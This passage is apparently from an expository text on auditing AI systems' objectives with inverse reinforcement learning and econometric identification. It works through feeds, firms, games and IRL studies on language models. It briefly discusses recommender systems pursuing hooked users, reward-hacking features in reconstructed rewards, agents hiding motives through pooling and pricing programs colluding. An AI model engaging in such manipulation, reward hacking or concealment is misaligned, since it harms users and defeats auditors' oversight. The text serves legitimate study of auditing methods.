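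Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly treat the agent as myopic, because they take the probability of an action to be proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. An auditor who applied such a method to the feed would conclude that the system's reward for bait is 1 higher than its reward for a useful post, whichever of the objectives above the system had. The auditor could never attribute the bait to a plan for the user, because the method assumes that the system considers only immediate reward.

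Economists usually pick a value for β instead. According to Hao and colleagues, most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while those that estimate it using further assumptions often find lower values. They studied farmers' crop choices in one Iowa county from 2012 to 2023. Assuming that payoffs rise with market profitability, they put β between 0.681 and 0.848 for fields where the farmer plants corn after corn about 40% of the time. A payoff ten years away keeps about 60% of its weight if β is 0.95, but only about 6% if β is 0.75.

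An AI system's developer may be able to say what discount factor they used in training. This is useful evidence, but the trained system's choices can reflect a different level of patience, just as its objective can differ from the training objective.

The assumed shock distribution also affects what can be inferred. Under the logit formula, an action that a system picks 88% of the time has twice the advantage of one it picks 73% of the time. If the difference between the two shocks were instead spread evenly over a range, the advantage would be only about 1.65 times as large. An auditor who wants to know how much more the system gains from bait with one kind of user than with another therefore relies partly on the shape of a distribution that nobody has observed. Abbring and Daljord report that without an assumption about this shape, choice data are consistent with any β between 0 and 1,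 even if the researcher assumes a specific formula for the payoffs.

### Setting one payoff to zero

With β and the shock distribution settled, the auditor still has to fix the reference action's payoffs, which econometricians usually set to zero. Zurcher's reference action was replacing the engine, and for the feed a useful post seems the natural choice. The probability of a useful post is 27% in both states, so with its payoffs set to zero, the procedure above gives both states a value of 13.13. The payoff for bait is then exactly 1, so the auditor recovers Reward 1.

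But the auditor would have recovered Reward 1 even if the system's true objective were Reward 2. Under Reward 2, showing a useful post to a hooked user has a payoff of 1, because the system gains from the user being hooked whatever it shows. Setting that payoff to zero assumes that the system gains nothing from the user being hooked, which is what the auditor was trying to find out.

The assumption would be harmless in a one-off choice, where adding 1 to the payoff of both posts whenever the user was hooked would not change the system's choices. In a dynamic problem, the same addition gives the system a reason to get the user hooked. Added to Reward 1, it would raise the share of bait from 73% to 87%. Adding a constant makes no difference only if it is the same in every state, but the usual convention fixes a separate number for each state.

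Kang calls the convention of setting the reference action's payoff to zero "a *normalization*, not a restriction". It's true that choice data can't refute the convention, because any choice probabilities are consistent with some payoff function that follows it. But Abbring and Daljord say that it is "not completely innocuous", because it can change what the model predicts after a policy change. Kang's point is of little help to an auditor, who usually wants to know the system's actual payoffs or how it would respond to a remedy.

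Hao and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki that data on firms' choices to enter and leave a market can't separate the cost of entering, the fixed cost of operating and the scrap value a firm gets on leaving. Researchers often set the scrap value to zero. Suppose entry really costs 10, the scrap value is really 4 and β is 0.9. With the scrap value set to zero, the same choices imply an entry cost of 6 and a fixed cost that is 0.4 higher in every period of operation, including the first. The model still fits perfectly. But a researcher predicting the effect of halving the entry cost would model a fall of 3, when the actual fall would be 5.

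Machine learning has a different convention, which leads to the opposite conclusion about the feed. Adversarial IRL, introduced in 2017, trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an imitator's while the imitator learns to fool it. Kang shows that even completely successful training recovers only the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which an econometrician could get by counting. Turning those into a reward requires further conditions, including that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action. In the feed, the only such reward that fits is 1.11 for each period with a hooked user and nothing for bait (plus any constant). So from the same log and the same β, an econometrician following the usual convention would report that the system is after clicks, while a machine-learning researcher would report that it is after hooked users, and both would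 have calculated correctly.

This dependence can be hard to see in published results. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) observe that until recently most positive results on identification concerned payoffs alone and took everything else as known. The problem also arises in models where several forward-looking firms compete. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021), a survey of these models, lists the discount factor and the biases from normalising payoffs among the problems they share with other models of forward-looking agents.

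The auditor can make one comparison without a reference payoff, but still needs β and the shock distribution. Magnac and Thesmar show that choices identify how much more the agent gains by taking some action now and the reference action next than by taking the reference action both times, if it chooses freely afterward in either case. In the feed, bait followed by a useful post is worth 1 more than two useful posts. Under Reward 1, all of this comes from the bait. Under Reward 2, with a calm user, 0.1 comes from the bait and 0.9 from having a hooked user when the useful post appears. The auditor can report the total, but can't divide it between these sources without further assumptions or a record of the same system in a sufficiently different environment.

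## When the system's way of deciding is also unknown

So far the auditor has assumed that the system chooses whatever best serves its payoffs, apart from random noise. But the system might plan badly, hold false beliefs about its users, or repeat a habit from training that serves no payoff. Its choices then depend on both its objective and how well it pursues it, neither of which the auditor knows.

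Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the system's way of deciding a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every state. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π. An auditor who knew π perfectly would still have one equation for two unknowns, p and R. Every possible reward function satisfies that equation with some planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always returns π. They were thinking of people, whose mistakes are systematic, but the argument applies to any agent.

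The two-state feed described earlier shows bait 73% of the time. A competent planner would do this if its reward for each bait post were 1. A perverse planner, which reverses the sign of every reward, would do the same if the reward were −1. Two sign errors that cancel out could produce this second case in software. Or the feed might use no reward at all and show bait 73% of the time because it learned to copy an older feed.

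The difference matters when someone tries to fix the feed. If the developer sets the payoff for bait to zero, the share falls to 50% under the competent and perverse planners but stays at 73% under the reflex. If an engineer corrects the perverse planner's sign error but misses the one in the reward, the share falls to 27%.

Changing the environment can distinguish payoffs that differ by potential shaping, but it can't distinguish a competent planner that maximizes a payoff from a perverse one that minimizes the negative of that payoff, because the two behave identically in every environment. It also can't rule out that the system acts by reflex if the auditor allows a separate reflex for each situation.

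A system that promotes bait everywhere is arguably pursuing bait, whatever plus or minus signs its code contains. This view defines an objective as what a system's choices tend to bring about, which assumes that the system plans competently. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measurements of goal-directedness are never objective and only indicate how well a formal model fits the system. An auditor can accept this as long as the model that fits also predicts what a remedy will do.

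### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Preferring the simplest compatible pair does not settle which reward the system pursues. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Given any compatible pair, a short piece of code can apply the planner to the reward to produce π, and another short piece can turn π into a degenerate pair. One such pair has a planner that always returns π and a reward of zero. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the largest immediate reward. Each of these pairs therefore needs a program at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest compatible pair. Reversing both signs also takes only a few extra characters, so simplicity gives no basis for choosing a reward over its negative.

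Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones. A full description of a human planner would have to include, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and it is less convincing for a machine whose planner may be a few lines of search code. Even if it is false, the sensible pair is only as simple as the degenerate ones. "Slightly longer" also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program of all, but would then have to justify choosing that language.

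### Who supplies the missing assumptions

The auditor needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions.

In one example, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence to mean that he does. In this hand, each reward is the exact negative of the other. One could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that hand also requires assumptions.

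Alice's beliefs are part of her planner, and the auditor can explain the same choices with different combinations of beliefs and payoffs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between treatments A and B, where a hidden variable decides which one works. An experimenter varies the probability that A is the one that works and notes the probability at which the agent switches from B to A. If the agent switches at one in three and cares only about cures, it must think A is twice as effective when A is the right treatment as B is when B is. But an agent that thinks them equally effective, and receives twice the payoff for a cure with A, switches at the same point. The experimenter therefore has to know either the beliefs or the payoffs to infer the other.

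The developer can supply some of the missing information about how an AI system decides, either by disclosing the code that picks the posts or by training a copy on a known reward and recording how it decides. The second method assumes that the deployed system plans the way the copy does. Analysts can add assumptions about payoffs, such as the condition cited in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that some known policy earns zero on average in every state. This condition identifies the payoffs exactly, but only after the analyst has settled how the agent decides.

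Users have planners too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they like them. The advertisements may have made the buyers want the products, or may have overridden their judgement without changing what they want. An auditor who estimates users' taste for bait from their clicks assumes that people click on what they want. Click logs can't settle whether a hooked user's clicks should count, because that depends on the user's interests.

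### How wrong the answer can be

Most IRL methods assume one of three planners. An optimal agent always takes a best action. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities given by the logit formula, but it values each action as if all its later choices would be optimal. A maximum-entropy agent, which has the entropy bonus, accounts for its own future randomness when valuing actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out what a perfect log reveals under each assumption, and what happens if the assumption is wrong.

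Under the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, the log determines the reward up to potential shaping and, when payoffs depend on what happens next, changes that keep the expected payoff of each action in each state the same. For example, if bait hooks users half the time, a system that earns 1 for each bait post behaves like one that earns 2 each time the bait works. All the rewards consistent with the log rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. Under the optimal model, the rewards consistent with the log have the same best policies but usually rank the others differently.

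An auditor who misjudges how noisy a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy agent is still recovers the right ranking of policies, because the error only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on how suboptimal such an agent will appear, which grows with the square of the mismatch and so is a hundred times smaller for a 10% error than for a 100% error. Skalse and Abate prove that no other mistake about the planner is safe in this way. If the auditor needs only the best policies, the Boltzmann model also works for any agent that tries every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whereas a model that assumes optimal behavior fails if it is wrong about the agent in any way.

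Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are worse. Skalse and Abate compare rewards using a distance called STARC, which ignores differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. It runs from 0 for rewards with the same ranking to 1 for opposite rewards. If the auditor is even slightly wrong about either one, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, where two rewards are almost unrelated.

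In the feed example, suppose the true discount factor is 0.9, and the system earns 200 in each period when the user is hooked but loses 179 on each bait post. Hooking a user is worth 0.9 × 200 = 180 today, so bait has a net advantage of 1 and the system shows it 73% of the time. An auditor learns of the 200 from the developer but assumes a discount factor of 0.91. Hooking a user then seems to be worth 182, so to explain the 73%, the auditor infers that the system loses 181 on each bait post. Combining these payoffs with the true discount factor gives a net advantage of −1 and a predicted bait share of 27%, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor reverses whether the inferred objective favors bait.

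This requires two huge payoffs that nearly cancel. If a hooked user were worth 1 and a bait post 0.1, the same error would change the net advantage only from 1 to 0.99. The theorems describe the worst case, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how large the error usually is. Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the observed choices can lead to large errors in the reward, but their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they concede may be unlikely.

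### Refitting under several planners

The auditor can test how much a verdict depends on the planner by fitting the same log several times with different assumptions about the planner. Suppose the feed shows bait to 73% of calm users and 95% of hooked ones. Under the logit formula, bait's total advantage over a useful post is 1 with calm users and 3 with hooked users. Each fit subtracts the value of having a hooked user in the next period. That value depends on the planner and the discount factor. The table gives the remaining payoff for bait, with the payoff for useful posts set to zero.

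| Assumed planner | Discount factor | Bait, calm user | Bait, hooked user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy | 0.9 | −0.56 | 1.44 |
| Boltzmann | 0.9 | −0.80 | 1.20 |
| Maximum-entropy | 0.5 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Considers only the current post | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Perverse maximum-entropy | 0.9 | 0.56 | −1.44 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, both competent planners imply that the system takes an immediate loss on calm users to hook them. That would be a serious finding, but it disappears with a discount factor of 0.5, so the auditor should report it only with evidence about the system's patience. A safer conclusion is that the reward for bait is 2 higher with hooked users than with calm ones, because this holds in all of the first four fits. The perverse planner reverses it, and only outside evidence, such as the code, can exclude that planner.

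Agreement between fits doesn't prove any of them right, because they may share a mistake. Here they all set the payoff for useful posts to zero. It therefore helps to include planners based on evidence about how the system decides. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them.

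### Attempts on language models

Researchers can test IRL on language models they have trained themselves, since they know which reward they used. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. In *Insights from the Inverse*, an early attempt, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a reward from a toxicity classifier. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the same models before this training, and fitted a reward that scored the non-toxic ones higher.

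On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward classified 84% correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train the models afresh. On one set of prompts, the smaller model's rate of toxic outputs fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The larger model's rate fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original reward. Because the original reward barely reduced the larger model's toxicity, the similar result is only weak evidence that the recovered reward matches the original.

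The accuracy figures measure how well the recovered reward agrees with toxicity labels, not with the reward used in training. The recovered rewards classified the sentences slightly better than the original reward did, which a perfect copy could not have done. The researchers also chose the paired outputs to differ in toxicity, so the comparison could easily have missed it if training had also taught the models to flatter readers.

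Sixty rounds of fitting on the smaller model produced 60 rewards. Eight scored above 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but some of these mainly penalized toxic text while others mainly rewarded clean text. This variety doesn't help an auditor who wants to know which reward the model pursues, though Joselowitz and colleagues consider it a strength because a practitioner can pick the reward that suits the task. When the original RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%. The method assumes that training succeeded, so it can't distinguish a model that is indifferent to toxicity from one that tries to avoid it and fails.

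In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow the range of rewards by focusing on failures, the pairs of outputs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They trained four models of 135 to 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text, and collected 20,000 pairs of outputs from before and after training for each model family. Their method finds failures using either the reward's own scores or toxicity labels, then adds a correction to the reward, fitted to those failures under stricter requirements.

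They scored the results by F1, by AUC (the chance that the reward ranks a random good output above a random bad one) and by a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2. These are the maximum-entropy results for Pythia-410M:

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using the reward's own scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Failure-aware, using toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |

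The best classifier was further from the true reward than standard IRL was. According to the paper's text, the version that uses the reward's own scores had the lowest STARC distance, but in its table the version with toxicity labels did. An auditor who didn't know the objective wouldn't have those labels.

Patel and colleagues also prove that the stricter requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit. But any requirement that excludes some rewards does that, and it may exclude the true one. For instance, requiring a wide gap between the scores of two outputs rules out the true reward if it scores them almost equally. The recovered rewards were still useful. Retraining with one of them cut toxic outputs to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the original reward.

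A learned reward can be useful for some purposes without being anybody's true objective. For example, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) learns a reward from examples of good responses and uses it to improve language models. Auditing, however, requires the reward to be the system's true objective. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) addresses the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, but the distribution covers only the rewards and ways of deciding that the researchers allow for. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs an RLHF-trained model's implicit objective as a separate reward network, then searches that network for features that correspond to reward hacking, meaning ways of scoring well without doing what the trainers wanted. Such a feature is evidence about the language model only if the reconstruction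 is accurate, and a good fit to the model's outputs does not establish that.

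## Inferring several agents' objectives from one equilibrium

So far, the auditor has studied one system in an environment that responds to it in a known way. Now suppose two delivery companies each let an AI system decide which towns to serve. Each system's best choice depends on what the other does, so the auditor has to infer two objectives from the same records. Those objectives may also be compatible with more than one outcome, in which case something else determines which one occurs.

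### One refusal, two motives

Even in a simple bargaining game, different motives can produce the same behavior. Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021), uses the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a Responder a share s of a pot worth 1. If the Responder rejects the offer, neither player gets anything. A Responder who cared only about the money from this one game would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones. They may dislike unfair treatment, or they may expect to play again and want a reputation for refusing low offers.

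In Clifton's model, any offer below 0.4 is unfair. Accepting an unfair offer is worth s − F to the Responder, where F is its dislike of unfairness. Rejecting the offer is worth I, the future gain the Responder expects from its reputation. The Responder therefore accepts an unfair offer only if

s > F + I

Suppose we observe that the Responder accepts offers above 0.2 and rejects offers below that. Then F + I is 0.2, but F could be 0.15 and I 0.05, or the other way round. More rounds of the same game won't separate F from I.

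Now a Proposer who has seen all these records plays the Responder once, and both know they will never meet again. I no longer matters, so the Responder will accept any offer above F. Suppose F is 0.15. An offer just above 0.15 would leave the Proposer with about 0.85. But if the Proposer started out 90% confident that F was 0.05, it is still 90% confident after seeing the records, so it expects an offer just above 0.05 to earn about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. It makes the lower offer, the Responder rejects it, and both get nothing.

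Clifton admits to choosing a prior that produces a bad outcome, and at 89% confidence the Proposer would have offered 0.15. However, the Proposer loses 0.10 by overestimating F and 0.85 by underestimating it. Its calculation already accounts for this difference but still leads to the wrong offer.

An auditor could face the same problem with an AI purchasing agent that turns down low offers. If the agent does so to protect its reputation, it may accept much worse terms from a seller it will never deal with again.

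Clifton argues that identification is harder with several agents because there is more to model, including what each agent believes about the others' beliefs, and because agents may have a reason to hide their motives. A Responder with a low F who expects more rounds can gain by behaving exactly like one with a high F. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, so observational equivalence can be deliberate.

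### Two firms and one market

The standard example in econometrics comes from *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003). The numbers are easiest to follow in a version from *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (Kaido, Molinari and Stoye, 2021). Two firms each decide whether to enter a market. Firm i earns εᵢ if it enters alone, εᵢ − θᵢ if its rival enters too, and zero if it stays out. θᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1, is how much less firm i earns when its rival also enters. Both firms know ε₁ and ε₂. The auditor doesn't know them, but assumes they are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

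If ε₁ is above θ₁ and ε₂ is above θ₂, both firms enter, which happens with probability (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂). If only firm 1 could make money alongside its rival, it enters alone, which happens with probability (1 − θ₁)θ₂. Firm 2 enters alone for the same reason with probability θ₁(1 − θ₂).

In the remaining cases, which have probability θ₁θ₂, the market can support either firm but not both. If either firm is in, the other does best to stay out, so both outcomes are equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs. That might depend on which firm is older, or on which company's software checks for new towns more often. Economists call whatever determines the outcome an equilibrium selection rule, and researchers usually can't observe it.

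Suppose that across a very large number of markets, both firms enter 25% of the time, firm 1 alone 40% and firm 2 alone 35%. The first figure gives an equation:

(1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) = 0.25

The other two give only inequalities, because the auditor doesn't know how the ambiguous markets were divided. Firm 1 must be alone at least as often as the payoffs force that outcome, so (1 − θ₁)θ₂ can't exceed 0.40. Combined with the equation, this means θ₁ is at least 0.35. The same reasoning for firm 2 shows that θ₂ is at least 0.40. The identified set is the curve of values that satisfy all three conditions. The table shows its two ends and one point in between.

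| θ₁ | θ₂ | Markets with two equilibria | Share of those that firm 1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.583 | 0.400 | 23.3% | 100% |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 25.0% | 60% |
| 0.350 | 0.615 | 21.5% | 0% |

In the first row, competition hurts firm 1 more, but firm 1 wins every ambiguous market. The last row reverses the firms' roles. Both rows fit the records perfectly, so the records can't show which firm competition hurts more. They do show that it hurts both firms, since neither θ can be zero.

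Economists used to get a single answer by adding assumptions, and Molinari describes the drawbacks. One approach used only the number of entrants, which is the same in every equilibrium. In this example, the auditor could learn only the product (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) from that number, and would have to assume something like equal θs to find each one. Other economists assumed a selection rule. If a coin toss decides the ambiguous markets, the shares above imply θs of about 0.474 and 0.524, so firm 2 suffers more. If firm 1 always moves first, they imply 0.583 and 0.400, so firm 1 suffers more. If an auditor picked either rule for convenience, that choice would determine which firm appeared to suffer more.

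Some econometricians went further and ruled out multiple equilibria altogether. Molinari explains that this required at least one firm to be unaffected by its rival, which removes the interaction they wanted to measure. Tamer pointed out that a model with several possible outcomes is incomplete, not incoherent, and can still be used. He also gave conditions under which the data identify both effects exactly. For instance, if firm 1 is certain to enter some markets whatever firm 2 does, firm 2's choice there no longer depends on a selection rule. Firm 2 will enter 60% of those markets if θ₂ is 0.400, but 38% if θ₂ is 0.615.

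With more firms or more choices, even computing the identified set becomes difficult. Koh (2026), in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information*, uses only the condition that an outcome can't occur more often than it is an equilibrium. This gives an outer set, which contains the whole identified set and may also contain values outside it. In the example above, it would include the pair of θs 0.35 and 0.40, although this pair implies that both firms enter 39% of markets. The range for each θ separately would stay the same. For a game of entry by Walmart and Kmart with nine unknown parameters, Koh's method took 112 seconds, while a search that approximated the identified set took 3.9 hours of computing time.

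### When several equilibria help

Multiple equilibria can also be informative. Tamer used them to construct a more precise estimator than existing ones. Sweeting (2009), in *The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials*, found a case where they help explain why firms behave alike.

Radio stations in the same city tend to play commercials at the same time. They may want their commercials to overlap, so that listeners who switch stations to avoid them find more commercials. Or certain times may suit every station better, whatever the others do. This is Manski's reflection problem again, since an observer of one city can't tell imitation from a common cause.

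Suppose that stations choose between 20 past the hour and 50 past, and let q be the share that choose 50 past. In a simplified logit version of such a game,

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + c(2q − 1)

where a is the general advantage of 50 past and c is the strength of the wish to coincide. If q is 0.9 in one city, then a + 0.8c = 2.20. The stations might have no wish to coincide (a = 2.20, c = 0), or 50 past might have no advantage of its own (a = 0, c = 2.75).

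Now suppose that in a similar city the stations have settled mostly on 20 past, and q is 0.2. This gives a second equation, a − 0.6c = −1.39, and solving the two gives c = 2.56 and a = 0.15. The clustering therefore comes almost entirely from the wish to coincide. The cities have the same payoffs but are in different equilibria, so comparing them lets the auditor separate a from c, which no amount of data from one city could do.

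The calculation fails if the cities differ in some relevant way. For example, if stations in the second city read the traffic news at 50 past, then *a* is lower there, which is enough to explain the different timing. Sweeting's data make this less likely. *Coordination Games, Multiple Equilibria and the Timing of Radio Commercials* (Sweeting 2005), an early draft, covers 147 local markets and reports that commercials clustered at different times in different markets during drivetime. More listeners switch stations then, and *The Strategic Timing Incentives of Commercial Radio Stations* (Sweeting 2009), the working-paper version, finds that the incentive to coordinate is much stronger in those hours. A local habit, such as when stations read the traffic news, could therefore explain the pattern only if it mattered mainly in drivetime.

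An auditor could try the same comparison with recommenders. If similar countries have the same ranking software, but feeds have settled at a lot of bait in some and very little in others, the platforms are probably responding to one another. The linear model of bait used earlier can't produce this pattern, because it has only one equilibrium when c is below 1.

### Rewards that fit one equilibrium

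In machine learning, inferring several agents' rewards from their joint behaviour is called multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) study the feasible reward set, which is all the rewards under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium.

Freihaut and Ramponi's main example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. Each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. An observer who sees only the first equilibrium can infer that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag, but not what either would get if the other hunted hare. The table compares the original game with two others from their paper that fit the same observation.

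| One hunter's payoff | Original | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, other hunts stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag, other hunts hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hare, other hunts stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hare, other hunts hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Equilibria without randomising | Both stag; both hare | Both stag | Both stag; one of each |

In the original game, a hunter who expects the other to hunt hare will do the same. In the first alternative, stag is the better choice whatever the other does. In the second, both hunting hare is the worst result, and an outcome where one hunts stag and the other hunts hare becomes an equilibrium. If the hunters were two AI systems cooperating on a task, the records couldn't show whether one would keep cooperating after the other stopped.

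The problem grows quickly with the number of actions. If two players have ten actions each, the game has 200 payoffs, but an equilibrium without randomisation gives only 18 inequalities about them.

A single agent's rewards are also ambiguous, but all of its optimal policies have the same value to it, whereas different equilibria of one game can have very different values to the players. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore consider a stricter definition that admits only rewards preserving every equilibrium of the original game. An auditor would struggle to apply this definition, because the records show only one equilibrium and computing even a single equilibrium is intractable in general.

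### Players who sometimes err

Many researchers instead assume that players choose with some randomness, which makes every action informative. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, each player takes better actions more often and correctly anticipates how often the others take theirs. In the usual logit version, the first player takes action a with probability

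μ(a) = exp(Σ ν(b)Q(a, b)/τ) / Σ exp(Σ ν(b)Q(a′, b)/τ)

Here ν(b) is the probability that the other player takes action b, and Q(a, b) is the first player's payoff when it takes a and the other player takes b. The sums inside the brackets run over the other player's actions, and the sum in the denominator runs over the first player's actions a′. The temperature τ measures how noisy the player's choices are. At a very high temperature the player chooses almost at random, and near zero it almost always takes a best action. An entropy bonus with weight τ has the same effect, as it does with a single agent, so machine-learning researchers call these games entropy-regularised.

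Freihaut and Ramponi apply this to the stag hunt. With the original payoffs, one hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. (These figures match temperatures of 2 and 1. The paper lists the first as 0.5, apparently giving its inverse.) Let X be the gain from choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and Y the gain from choosing hare over stag when the other hunts hare. The logit formula gives one equation for each hunter:

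0.89X − 0.11Y = 2 ln(0.78/0.22) = 2.53

0.78X − 0.22Y = ln(0.89/0.11) = 2.09

The solution is X = 2.97 and Y = 1.03, close to the true values of 3 and 1. Since both are positive, each hunter does best to match the other. This excludes both alternative games in the table, but the individual payoffs remain unknown.

This success depends on assuming that both hunters have the same payoffs and that the auditor knows their temperatures. If the temperatures were equal and the hunters behaved alike, the two equations would be identical and couldn't determine both unknowns. Suppose instead that the auditor wrongly believes both temperatures are 1. The right-hand side of the first equation becomes 1.27, which gives X = 0.44 and Y = −7.9. The auditor would then conclude that stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Skalse and Abate found that misjudging a single agent's noise only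 rescales the inferred reward, but when there are two agents, misjudging the noise of one can change which game they appear to be playing.

The entropy bonus leaves more than one equilibrium at some temperatures, although Freihaut and Ramponi say it leaves only one. If both hunters have a temperature of 0.25, the original stag hunt has three quantal response equilibria in which they behave alike. They choose stag about 3% of the time in one, 13% in another and almost always in the third. So when players make few mistakes, the auditor may again need to know how they settled on one equilibrium.

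### What the assumptions buy

Freihaut and Ramponi show that without the assumption of equal payoffs, a perfect record reveals only the average payoff of each of a player's actions, weighted by how often the other player takes each of its own. If the other player starts behaving differently, the weights change and the old averages no longer predict what the first player will do. In a game that continues over time, potential shaping makes even these averages ambiguous.

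They do find a case in which the rewards are identified up to a constant. The game must be zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss, and each reward must be the sum of one part that depends on the first player's action and another that depends on the second's. But in a one-off game, the second condition means neither player's best action depends on what the other does. In the entry game it would set both θs to zero, so an auditor couldn't use this result to learn how two systems affect each other.

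*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows for such interaction in zero-sum games, but assumes that payoffs are weighted sums of known features, such as margin and market share for a pricing program. If the players have m and n actions, the logit formula gives m + n − 2 equations. The players' behaviour identifies the weights if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights. With ten actions each, the auditor can recover up to 18 weights, whereas an unrestricted zero-sum game has 100 separate payoffs. If there are too few independent equations, the method gives a set of possible weights that fit.

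Liao and colleagues suggest using their approach to audit pricing programs, and mention evidence that such programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level. But their identification theorem assumes a zero-sum game, so it doesn't cover two shops that both keep prices high, since they can both profit at their customers' expense. An auditor who imposed the zero-sum assumption would rule out any shared gain from high prices before looking at the data.

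Liao and colleagues also take the temperature as known. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, drop that assumption and find that doubling both the temperature and every payoff leaves behaviour unchanged. A careful player with little at stake can therefore look identical to an erratic player with a lot at stake. The paper resolves this by fixing the overall size of the payoff weights in advance, so that the weights and the temperature are identified if the equations are sufficiently varied and the players don't choose completely at random.

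A wrong guess about the overall size doesn't affect the relative weights. If the true size is 5 and the true temperature is 2, an auditor who assumes a size of 1 will infer a temperature of 0.4, but will still correctly infer whether the system puts more weight on margin or market share. However, the model gives both players the same temperature, so its conclusions may be wrong if one player is noisier than the other, as the stag hunt showed.

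All these results also depend on the logit formula. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that if researchers don't restrict the distribution of the random shocks, quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game with a finite table of payoffs.

To see how, suppose stag is worth 1 more to a hunter than hare, on average, yet the hunter chooses hare 90% of the time. The logit formula rules this out because it always makes the better action more likely. But suppose a private shock also changes the value of hare to the hunter, by +2 with probability 0.9 and by −18 with probability 0.1. The shock averages zero, and the hunter prefers hare whenever it is +2, so the behaviour fits the equilibrium perfectly. If suitable shocks can reconcile any payoffs with any behaviour, a good fit is no evidence that the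 inferred payoffs are right. That evidence has to come from reasons to believe in a particular distribution of shocks.

An auditor may have better reasons to assume the logit formula and a particular temperature for AI systems than economists have for people, because developers often train systems with an entropy bonus and know its weight. But that weight describes the deployed system only if training came close to an equilibrium and the operator hasn't since changed how the system randomises. The auditor would also need this information from the developer of every system in the market, since an error about one system can distort inferences about the others.

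## Outcomes that competition and entry fix whatever the objective

In the cases so far, a system's objective affected the outcome, but other causes could have produced the same outcome. Some outcomes don't depend on the objective. If people can enter a market freely, they keep entering until they would do no better there than elsewhere. This fixes what they earn, whatever the company that runs the market wants.

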